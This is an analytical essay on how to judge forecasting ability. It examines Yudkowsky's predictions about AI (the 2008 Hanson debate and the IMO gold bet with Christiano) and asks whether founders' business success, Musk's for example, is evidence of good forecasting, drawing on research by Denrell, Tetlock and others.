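- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a "brain in a box in a basement". A small team would find some deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself, and the AI would soon be powerful enough to take over the world.
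- By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, as he later recalled. Garfinkel thinks the arguments for this still had large gaps.
- In 2016 Yudkowsky's introduction to AI risk relied on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem that anyone with consistent enough preferences acts as if maximising some numerical score. Critics reply that this tells us little or nothing about how a future AI will behave.

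The most extreme number in Garfinkel's account is his claim that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. In a footnote, Garfinkel explains that Hanson had brought up the figure, and that Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. Garfinkel is right that the prediction would still be very extreme at ten orders of magnitude, but readers who skip the footnote will think Yudkowsky was surer of the number than he was.

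### How the disputable claims look in late 2026

The 2008 debate covered several questions, and Yudkowsky has done well on some and badly on others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went through a number of them in May 2022, in the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Developments since then have mostly fit Christiano's verdicts:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by late 2026 |
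|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI matter? | Sooner than most people think | Possibly not for centuries | Yudkowsky |
| General or specialised designs? | General | Many separate modules | Yudkowsky |
| What drives progress? | A few deep insights | Computing power and data | Hanson |
| Who will build it? | Possibly one small team | Many contributors | Hanson |
| How sudden will the change be? | Very sudden | Gradual | Hanson so far, but still open |

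Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano that a team of ten might still reach the frontier, because OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released its GPT-2 language model and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, another commenter counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as counterevidence.

In December 2026 the strongest models still come from a few large companies with enormous data centres. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. So AI is now helping to improve AI, as Yudkowsky expected, but over years and with huge amounts of computing power, as Christiano expected. A sudden jump could still come, but Garfinkel seems right that Yudkowsky was much too confident in 2008 about how little computing power and how few people it would take.

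Christiano nonetheless judged that Yudkowsky's views had held up better overall than Hanson's. Hanson had predicted, for example, that AI would use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could make sense of ordinary human writing, and language models proved this wrong. But being closer to the truth than one opponent is a modest achievement, and someone who cared mainly about computing power could reasonably conclude that Hanson did better.

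The 50% chance of doom is harder to check. AI has become far more capable since 2022, and methods for controlling it are still imperfect. These are good reasons to take the risk seriously, but they don't show that the arguments available in the early 2010s justified an estimate of 50%. No event could settle the dispute about coherence arguments, since it concerns whether a conclusion follows from a theorem. Garfinkel later said that commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, and that he might drop the example.

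### Cherry-picked examples and youthful mistakes

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a more comprehensive review would surely be more favourable to Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many readers already respected Yudkowsky a great deal and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Some commenters replied that readers might mistake the post for a balanced assessment because of its neutral title.

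Garfinkel later regretted not explaining how he had found the examples. After reading old papers, posts and mailing lists, he had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show they were representative and dropped the claim about each stage.

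That claim would have been much better evidence than the list. Yudkowsky has published so much that a few failures would be unsurprising, but nobody has more than a handful of beliefs that guide whole stages of a career. If two out of four or five failed outright, a critic could not have overlooked many successes. But, as Garfinkel recognised, "guiding belief" is a vague category, and a critic can easily choose the beliefs that turned out worst.

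Other commenters objected to using predictions Yudkowsky made at about 20 and later disowned with the rest of his work from that period. Garfinkel considered comparing them to a bad high-school essay but rejected the comparison, because very few people that age start an organisation and devote years to preventing the disaster they predict. He also found the nanotechnology prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

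The similarity makes the old prediction relevant, but people's judgment can change a lot in 20 years. Still, Garfinkel could hardly have avoided old examples, because predictions about world-changing technology take decades to resolve. The clearest cases in anyone's record will tend to be predictions they made when young.

It would help to know whether Yudkowsky learned from these mistakes. Garfinkel thinks he hasn't shown it, because when Yudkowsky writes about his early errors, he mostly discusses failing to see how hard it would be to make AI safe, and says little about his overconfident dates. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, pointed out that Yudkowsky had admitted he wouldn't have predicted the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and had lost money betting that it would improve more slowly. In that case AI progressed faster than he expected, so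 his errors don't all come from expecting too much too soon.

### Can readers keep the ideas and discount the confidence?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's conclusion more than to his examples. Ngo argued that most people who couldn't be accused of a mixed record had avoided making big claims, often because they never had the ideas to begin with. He argued that anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed record. He thought people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's.

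Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for it and keeping Yudkowsky's worldview. If Yudkowsky's probabilities for his main claims are twice as high as they should be, a reader can treat his 90% as 45%. Ngo thought that a factor of two would rarely change a decision about whether to fund a project in a field as uncertain as AI safety.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that the exact probability can matter enormously. Work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity is only useful for that purpose if AI doesn't do it first:

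| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of futures in which the pandemic work can help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was about 99.99%, while Ngo guessed it was around 95%. The pandemic work is 500 times as valuable at 95% as at 99.99%. Ngo answered that people should divide their money and effort among a few worldviews instead of adopting anyone's probabilities, which would make these differences less important. But as Shah pointed out, they would still have to choose how much to give Yudkowsky's worldview, and cutting its share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of their resources.

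Ngo's correction also requires knowing how overconfident Yudkowsky is. Halving 99.99% gives about 50%, while a milder correction might lower it to 95%. A reader could choose between these by checking how often Yudkowsky's near-certain claims have come true, but nobody has a representative set of them.

Ngo also argued that some public figures say what their own reasoning implies, while others first adjust their estimates towards what other experts think. The first group will look more overconfident in public, even if both would make the same bets. If Yudkowsky belongs to the first group, his stated probabilities may exaggerate his real overconfidence, much as an announced target can exaggerate a founder's optimism.

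Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, defended him more strongly. Garfinkel had noted, as a point against Yudkowsky, that many researchers now gave less weight to his favoured scenario than when they entered the field. Gwern replied that the field wouldn't exist without Yudkowsky. He argued that if a small move away from Yudkowsky's views counts against him, the much larger move towards them since the 1990s, when hardly anyone worried about AI, should count in his favour. Gwern also argued that modern AI, with its simple and very general designs, looks more like what Yudkowsky described than what Hanson described.

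Garfinkel agreed that the larger move was to Yudkowsky's credit, but denied that it showed good calibration. He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people would have raised their estimates but kept them much closer to 0% than to 50%. The forecaster would have noticed something others missed, but could still have been far too confident.

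This seems right, and Gwern may also have given Yudkowsky too much credit. Yudkowsky had been arguing for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Another commenter found a December 1998 message in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained to him that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally, which is now one of the field's central ideas.

Garfinkel later accepted that his main claim was "under-supported", because he had listed Yudkowsky's mistakes without weighing them against his early insights and many years of thinking about AI. He said he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are. He still thought Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, so he and Garfinkel disagree mostly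 about how much this matters when deciding whom to listen to.

### Whether unscored remarks make a track record

A month before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no meaningful forecasting record, because he seldom gave probabilities that anyone could score. Jotto999 was reacting to posts in which Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus forecasters for being slow to expect advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed to have a great forecasting record. Jotto999 agreed and changed "claimed" to "implied".

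Yudkowsky replied that his mockery contained a successful prediction. By April 18, 2022, the date that Metaculus users expected for a weak form of general AI had moved about five years closer. That day, he asked what their forecast would look like in three more years. He says his question implied that the date would move again, and by May 12 it had moved about another five years closer.

Other commenters were unconvinced. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it anyway. A user called artifex argued that the forecast was so volatile that it was almost certain to drop by five years at some point in the next three. Its later movements support this, since anyone who hinted at a large move in either direction would soon have been right. The expected date was June 2036 at one point in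 July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time after that.

When Garfinkel's post came out, Jotto999 shared it on Twitter. Bensinger accused him of a double standard for promoting a list of unscored failures after refusing to count Yudkowsky's unscored successes as a track record. Jotto999 answered that Garfinkel's list wasn't a real track record either, but that when someone suggests they have been anticipating events well, it is fair to point out things they said that look wrong.

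Bensinger is right that the same standard should apply to Yudkowsky's failures and successes. The failed predictions from around 2000 are good evidence against the claim that his foresight has always been exceptional, but they can't show that it is worse than average. One commenter noted that he bought stocks on March 23, 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. That was an excellent decision, but a single success is weak evidence of how well he forecasts in general.

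Bensinger also doubted that scored forecasts would settle much. He guessed that a hundred predictions about narrow AI benchmarks would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence for judging how well someone thinks about human-level AI. Even if he is right, Yudkowsky has made far fewer than a hundred scored forecasts.

### The bets that can be scored

In 2022 a public registry of bets listed two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. One was at even odds. In the other, he risked 1 unit to win 20 from Gwern, which is a fair bet if the chance of winning is 1 in 21, or about 5%. A person who made two fair bets at those odds would lose both about 48% of the time (0.5 × 20/21), so the two losses are almost no evidence of poor forecasting.

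The best-known bet is with Christiano, over whether an AI would by 2025 win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The only stake was credit for being closer.

In July 2025 an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, as graded by the Olympiad's coordinators. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to "yes" on December 9, with Christiano's confirmation.

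Yudkowsky won, but the result shouldn't change many minds about him. A reader can use Bayes' rule to compare the two forecasters:

Odds favouring Yudkowsky after the result = odds before × (0.16 / 0.08) = odds before × 2

Someone who thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were equally likely to have the better understanding of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Someone who favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

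Even a factor of two is probably too much. It would be right if each person's probability had followed directly from his view of AI, but neither spent long on the question. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that telling people to double the weight they give Yudkowsky would be unreasonable, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

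Both men also thought the event was unlikely. Their Brier scores were 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. A commenter wrote that most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would probably have gone higher than 16%. When another commenter opened a prediction market on the bet, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. Early prices in such a small market aren't very reliable, but this is some evidence that Yudkowsky's forecast, though better than Christiano's, was worse than other people's.

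Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the Olympiad usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025. The systems from Google and OpenAI solved the five easier problems, just enough for gold, and failed on the hard one. With a second hard problem, they might have solved only four and missed gold, although the cutoff for gold might also have been lower.

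Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. AIs' failures on the hardest problem in 2025 fit his doubts. But Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so it can't be used to compare their forecasting.

In the discussion of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained his 8% estimate. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He blamed his first reaction partly on a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and noted that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most. He also said that AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, meaning he had seen only about a 10% chance of faster progress.

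The result could reasonably change someone's view of AI more than their view of either forecaster. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

Showing who forecasts better would take many more bets like this one. Suppose Yudkowsky says 16% and Christiano says 8% on a long series of unrelated questions, and 16% is always correct. On average, the odds would favour Yudkowsky by 10 to 1 only after about 67 questions. The two tried to find more disagreements that would resolve soon, but settled on only this one. Yudkowsky did, however, name some events he thought fit Christiano's view of the future better than his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends.

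## Whether business success is evidence of good forecasting

Yudkowsky has made too few bets to show how well he forecasts, but some people think his achievements are a better test. In the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a user called MondSemmel argued that people don't need a scoring rule to assess their judgment, because they can look at real-world results. By that standard, MondSemmel said, Yudkowsky deserved enormous credit for founding the LessWrong community and for worrying about AI decades before most people did. Jotto999 replied that Musk has also done great things, yet makes extreme predictions that will probably turn out to be wrong.

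MondSemmel thought the argument also worked for Musk. One success could be luck, but the odds of repeated success by luck "get very low, very quickly", so MondSemmel concluded that someone who keeps succeeding must be doing some kind of implicit forecasting correctly.

### What a successful company has to get right

Business success can be evidence of good forecasting because a founder's decisions about whom to hire, which design to build and how much cash to keep all depend on predictions. Suppose a rocket reaches orbit only if 100 separate engineering judgments are all correct. A team that gets each one right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of success, while a team that gets each one right 99% of the time has a 37% chance. Reaching orbit would be good evidence that the rocket's builders are almost always right about such things, even if the founder was wrong about the launch date. Hardly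 any of these predictions would appear in the public record.

Musk's companies have succeeded on a huge scale. In *SpaceX went from three consecutive rocket explosions and near-bankruptcy in 2008*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes SpaceX's stock market launch in June 2026 as the biggest in history.

Engineers make most of the judgments that go into a rocket, and they don't have to be right the first time if they can test the result and try again. Musk said of Tesla's early days that "almost every decision we made was wrong," according to Fortune (2015). *Elon Musk Confessions* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) gives examples. Tesla planned to put another start-up's electric drive system into a Lotus sports car, but ended up using only 6% to 7% of the original technology. It first bought battery packs from a company in Thailand that made barbecues, and it lost money on essentially every car it sold until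 late 2009.

Founders like to tell such stories after they succeed, so Musk may be exaggerating. Still, Tesla did have to redesign the car and replace many of its suppliers. It seems to have survived largely by noticing its mistakes and fixing them before the money ran out. That takes good judgment, but it is a different ability from predicting correctly.

In a similar reply to MondSemmel, Jotto999 argued that success is strong evidence of other abilities, which people shouldn't confuse with forecasting. One such ability is persistence. Fortune (2023) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen believes Musk "should have lost both Tesla and SpaceX" and saved them by refusing to give up. If Andreessen is right, a founder with a more accurate view of the companies' chances might have quit.

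### How many founders succeed twice by luck

Suppose 1,000 founders each start two ventures, and every venture has a 10% chance of success. About 810 founders will fail twice, 180 will succeed once, and 10 will succeed twice, although none of them is any better than the others. The public will mostly hear about the ten. (People draw strong conclusions from such examples even when they know someone has selected them, as Lifchits and colleagues found.)

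Real founders do differ in ability, so now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are skilled and have a 30% chance each time, while the other 950 still have 10%:

| Successes in a row | Skilled founders | Ordinary founders | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 59% |

MondSemmel is right that repeated success is evidence of skill. Two successes raise the chance that a founder is skilled from 5% to 32%, though about two-thirds of founders who succeed twice are still ordinary ones who were lucky. A third success raises the chance above half.

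The table assumes that a first success doesn't affect the second venture. Another commenter, TAG, questioned this, noting that success may breed more success "irrespective of other factors". It clearly did for Musk. *Master Plan, Part Deux* (Musk, 2016) explains that he paid for Tesla's first steps with the money he had made from PayPal. Suppose a first success raises an ordinary founder's chance in the next venture from 10% to 30%, and a skilled founder's from 30% to 45%. About 35 founders would then succeed twice instead of 14, but only 19% of the 35 would be skilled.

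In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) show that a success after a failure can be better evidence of ability than two successes. In their model, half of the people are of high quality, which means only that they have some trait that makes success more likely. They succeed on their first attempt 60% of the time, and the others 40%. A first success brings money and contacts that help both groups, so their chances on the second attempt rise to 70% and 59.5%. Because the gap between the groups has narrowed, a second success raises the probability that someone is of high quality only from 60% to 64%.

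After a failure, high-quality people succeed 50% of the time. If lower-quality people succeed about 5% of the time, someone who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance of being high-quality. If they succeed 30% of the time, that chance is only 53%, so the result depends on how hard it is for lower-quality people to recover from failure.

Denrell and colleagues found a pattern like this among Canadian players in the National Hockey League. Players whom Canada's junior league had not initially selected scored more points and earned higher salaries than players it had initially selected. An experiment on music downloads also showed this pattern. Among songs that reached the same final market share, those that started out unpopular were better than those that started out popular.

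Musk's defenders can point to 2008, when both of his main companies nearly failed. He described that year in Stanford eCorner's *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2015). SpaceX's first three launches had failed, and it could afford only one more, which worked. Tesla's funding round had fallen apart in the recession, and Musk closed a new one on Christmas Eve, in the last hour of the last day possible. Many founders would not have recovered, so the companies' survival is stronger evidence of Musk's ability than a later success with plenty of money would be.

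Musk's reputation also depended heavily on a single launch. If SpaceX's fourth rocket had failed too, people might now remember him as someone who lost a fortune on rockets and electric cars. But the forecasts he made before that launch would have been just as good or bad as they are now.

### Good bets and accurate forecasts

A founder can also be right to start a company that will probably fail. Suppose a venture has a 10% chance of returning 50 times the money invested, and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns five times the investment, so it is worth starting for anyone who can afford the likely loss. It would be profitable on average with any chance of success above 2%.

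A founder who thinks the chance is 10% and one who thinks it is 90% will therefore make the same decision:

| | Realistic founder | Overconfident founder |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of success | 10% | 90% |
| Starts the venture | Yes | Yes |
| Average return on $1 | $5 | $5 |
| Average Brier score | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The overconfident founder's forecasts are very inaccurate, but on average that founder's ventures earn as much per dollar invested as the other founder's. Nobody can tell the two founders apart by looking at which ventures they started or how many succeeded.

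The founders' beliefs matter more when they decide how much to invest. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets, the realistic founder should invest about 8% of their wealth and the overconfident founder about 90%. If the venture fails, the realistic founder keeps 92% of their wealth and the overconfident one keeps 10%. If it succeeds, the realistic founder ends up with 5 times their original wealth and the overconfident one with 45 times.

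Suppose 500 founders of each kind start with the same wealth and make one such bet. About 50 in each group will succeed, and the overconfident winners will be the richest because they bet more. A list of the richest founders may therefore contain unusually many people who bet more than they should have and were lucky.

Musk says he was realistic about the odds. In the 2015 Stanford interview, he recalled giving SpaceX and Tesla "maybe 10%" chance of success when they started. Fehrenbacher reports that Musk repeated the 10% figure for Tesla at its 2016 shareholder meeting and said he had wanted to provide 99% of its first major funding round so that his friends and other investors wouldn't lose their money. When SpaceX went public, he said he had given it "less than a 10% chance" (Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*).

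These accounts agree with each other, but Musk gave all of them more than a decade after the two companies began, and he may have understated the odds because that makes a better story. His investment in Tesla doesn't show that he thought success was unlikely either, because a founder who was certain of success might also have put up 99% of the money to own more of the company. But hindsight may have inflated the odds he remembers, as it did for the people who forecast the outcomes of Nixon's trips, so his original estimates could have been even lower than 10%.

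If the 10% figure is accurate, Musk expected his two most successful companies to fail, so their success isn't an example of good forecasting. Each forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, but that doesn't make 10% a bad estimate. Musk wrote in 2016 that Ford and Tesla were the only American car companies that had never gone bankrupt, so the chances for a new one were clearly poor. Denrell (2013) similarly argues in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, given what anyone knew at the time.

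Musk may also be much better at judging whether a hard project will ever work than at judging when. This would explain how he can miss most of his dates and still run such successful companies, since a company can survive a long delay if investors keep funding it. But two remembered estimates are very weak evidence for this.

### When a correct bold prediction is a bad sign

Sometimes a person's success does involve a clear prediction. For example, an economist might correctly forecast a crash that nobody else expects, or a founder might correctly bet on a product that everyone else dismisses. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correct predictions like these can be a sign of poor forecasting.

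Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who consider all the available information seldom predict them. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasters who overreact to a single signal predict extreme outcomes more often, and so correctly predict more of them.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only about 2% of them are above 2. Before each outcome, two forecasters see the same signal, which is the outcome plus a random error that varies just as much as the outcomes do. A very high signal usually contains a large error, so the best forecast is half the signal. A careful forecaster says this, while an overreacting one takes the signal at face value. In 10,000 tries, 228 outcomes will be above 2, and the two forecasters will do about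 this well:

| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts above 2 | 23 | 786 |
| Of those, outcomes that were above 2 | 14 | 145 |
| Share of those forecasts that were right | 61% | 18% |
| Average error over all forecasts | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many extreme outcomes but is less accurate overall. Their average error is no smaller than that of someone who always predicts 0. If the two kinds of forecaster were equally common, someone who had just made a correct extreme prediction would be about ten times as likely to be the overreacting kind as the other kind.

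Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments. People who made wild predictions that came true were, on average, the worst predictors. Warwick Business School quotes Denrell as saying that the wild predictions in the laboratory came from people with a high tolerance for risk and for being nonconformist. Professional forecasters may make bold predictions just to get publicity, but that motive is much weaker in an experiment, so it is less likely to explain the wild predictions there.

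Denrell and Fang also examined three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events (six) had the worst overall accuracy, with forecasts off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the actual result in the last period by correctly predicting high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

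The pattern held beyond the two analysts. According to a post on the finance blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as a correct unusual call if both it and the outcome were more than 20% above or below the average forecast. Forecasters with a higher share of such calls tended to have larger average errors, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.53.

The post strongly criticizes the study for covering only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and for using a 20% measure that the post's author, who had worked on forecasting research, had never seen before. Three years is short enough that a few surprises in interest rates could have affected most of the results. The post also argues that the correlation would arise by chance, because forecasters who stray far from the average usually have large errors.

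This last objection is partly right. People whose forecasts strayed from the average at random would show the same pattern, so the survey can't prove that overreaction was the cause. But the practical lesson holds either way. If the unusual forecasts had mostly come from real insight, the people with the most correct ones should have had smaller errors than everyone else, and they didn't.

The economists may also have exaggerated on purpose. Denrell says he and Fang chose these forecasts because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic, but a wish for attention could still have made them extreme in either direction. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) used the Journal's panel in a study prompted by earlier research on such incentives. If the economists did exaggerate, their correct bold calls would still be a bad guide to the accuracy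 of their public forecasts, but their private judgment could have been fine.

In a later study with far more data, *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, Deaves, Lei and Schröder examined over 20,000 forecasts of the German stock market between 2003 and 2010. They expected people whose forecasts varied most to be less accurate, but noted that this was far from obvious, since someone who knew the future would also make extremely variable forecasts. The people with the most variable forecasts did have larger errors, and leaving out 2007 and 2008, when markets were in turmoil, made little difference.

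Removing these people also improved the panel's average forecast. From early 2004 on, the full panel's average explained only about 1% more of the variation in returns than a simple historical average did. When Deaves and colleagues dropped the 70% of forecasters whose forecasts had varied most over the previous year, the figure rose to 4.4%. Dropping the 30% with the largest recent errors instead raised it to 4.2%, so a history of extreme forecasts was about as useful as a history of large errors for deciding whom to drop.

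This supports the general idea, but the study looked at all extreme forecasts, while Denrell and Fang's more surprising claim is about the ones that came true. Stock prices are also unusually hard to predict, so an extreme forecast is nearly always a mistake. In a field where some people know much more than others, a correct bold prediction could easily be a sign of good forecasting. In the invented example, a forecaster with a perfect signal would predict all 228 extreme outcomes with no false alarms.

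Denrell extends the argument to founders, saying that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. This goes well beyond the evidence. The economists in the survey had almost no influence over what they forecast, while a founder can spend ten years making a prediction come true. Founders may also know things about their own technology that nobody else does. Denrell's warning is more convincing when founders give advice about other industries, where neither advantage applies.

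To tell whether a founder's correct bold predictions came from insight or overreaction, people need to know how many of the founder's other bold predictions failed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that some researchers compare weather models by scoring only the forecasts made when an extreme event occurred, which leaves out false alarms. Musk's admirers make the same mistake if they cite his correct bet on reusable rockets without counting his failed robotaxi predictions.

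### Why success can't replace a score

Repeated success is a good reason to take a founder's next company seriously. An investor deciding whether SpaceX will eventually get a new rocket to work should give weight to the rockets it has already flown. To judge when the new rocket will fly, they should rely on the company's past delays. They have little reason to trust Musk's view of an election or an epidemic.

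A company's success depends on the predictions of thousands of people. A founder who hires excellent engineers and lets them make the decisions can succeed while predicting little more than who will be good at the job. If the founder then ignores those engineers when announcing a date, the company's record is a poor guide to whether it will meet that date.

Even a very successful founder starts only a handful of companies, and each takes years to succeed or fail. That is too few results to tell whether a founder who gave a venture a 70% chance of success should have given it 60%. The results also don't show what chance the founder gave it, because the same venture can be worth starting at 10% or 90%. A founder who wrote down the probability that each new hire, test and supplier would work out would have hundreds of results within a year or two, and could learn from them long before the company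 succeeded or failed.

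## Whether accuracy on bold predictions carries over to everyday ones

Few founders write down probabilities for their everyday predictions, so critics judge their forecasting by their bold public ones. This works only if people who are bad at bold predictions are also bad at everyday ones. If forecasting involves several separate skills, a founder could be bad at predicting when new inventions will arrive but good at predicting whether a supplier will deliver on time.

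### How bold predictions differ from everyday ones

The two kinds of prediction differ in at least five ways:

| | Bold public prediction | Everyday prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Most new cars will drive themselves in ten years" | "The brake supplier will deliver on Thursday" |
| Time horizon | Years | Days or weeks |
| Feedback | Rare and late | Frequent and quick |
| Control over the outcome | Partial, and easy to overrate | Anything from none to nearly complete |
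| Personal stake | The founder's reputation and the company's value | Usually small |
| Novelty | Nobody has done it before | It has happened many times |

Most of these differences make everyday predictions easier. A founder who has ordered from the same supplier 50 times can predict the next delivery from the share of orders that came on time, but there is no such record for the first robotaxi. A founder also has reasons to sound optimistic about a launch date that don't apply to a delivery of brakes.

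Almost anyone's everyday predictions will come true more often than their bold ones, so critics need to know whether a founder who does worse than other people on bold predictions also does worse on everyday ones. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

### How stable accuracy is in forecasting tournaments

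The strongest evidence for a general forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, and each season the project moved the most accurate 2% into teams of "superforecasters".

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews later research on these data. In one analysis of 515 forecasters, who had answered an average of 43 questions each, researchers randomly split the questions into two sets. Forecasters' accuracy on one set correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster who ranked in the top half on one set would have a 77% chance of ranking in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

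Rankings were less stable from one year to the next. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the second and third seasons (412 forecasters) and 0.44 between the third and fourth (244 forecasters). A forecaster in the more accurate half one year therefore had roughly a 62% to 65% chance of being in it again the next. These figures exclude the superforecasters, which probably makes accuracy look less stable than it was.

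Even the 0.75 depends on having many questions. A standard formula (Spearman–Brown) gives the correlation between two records of n similar questions each, where r is the correlation between single questions:

Correlation = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With about 21.5 questions in each half, a correlation of 0.75 between the halves implies a correlation (r) of only about 0.12 between two single questions. So doing badly on one question is very weak evidence of how the forecaster will do on another, even one of the same type. With five questions on each side, the correlation would be about 0.41.

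Some participants traded in prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, and their rankings by earnings were even less stable, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18. Atanasov and colleagues had expected this, because one large bet can account for much of a trader's profit or loss. But the very best traders' skill carried over when the project moved them into elite teams that gave probabilities, where they did about as well as people who had qualified by giving probabilities.

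Part of what carries over seems to be general reasoning ability. Atanasov and Himmelstein list correlations of about 0.1 to 0.35 between forecasting accuracy and scores on tests of numeracy and logical reasoning. Another part is how people revise their forecasts. Forecasters who revised their probabilities in small steps on one set of questions tended to be more accurate on a different set, with a correlation of 0.45. A founder who seldom revises a bold forecast until its deadline has passed may do the same with everyday ones.

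However, the tournament questions were all rather alike. The organisers wrote them, and half resolved within 82 days. The forecasters had no influence on the outcomes and received regular scores. Accuracy carried over from questions about an election in one country to questions about a treaty in another, but that doesn't show whether it carries over from a founder's ten-year predictions to forecasts of next week's deliveries.

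### Across time horizons and subjects

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closer to testing this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about how well experts predict politics and economics. He collected forecasts from 284 experts over 20 years, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, and Journal of Accountancy puts the number of questions at 82,361. Because the experts answered both short-term and long-term questions, inside and outside their specialties, Tetlock could check whether the same people did well on each kind. Atanasov and Himmelstein report the correlations, and the last column converts them in the same way as before:

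| What Tetlock compared | Correlation | Chance of being in the same half on both |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 | 68% |
| Discrimination on short-term and long-term questions | 0.44 | 65% |
| Calibration inside and outside the expert's specialty | 0.39 | 63% |
| Discrimination inside and outside the expert's specialty | 0.31 | 60% |

Experts who were badly calibrated about the distant future tended to be badly calibrated about the near future too, and those badly calibrated in their own field tended to be badly calibrated in others. This is probably the best evidence for the critics' broad conclusion, but there were many exceptions. Of the experts in the worse half for calibration in their specialty, about 37% would be in the better half outside it.

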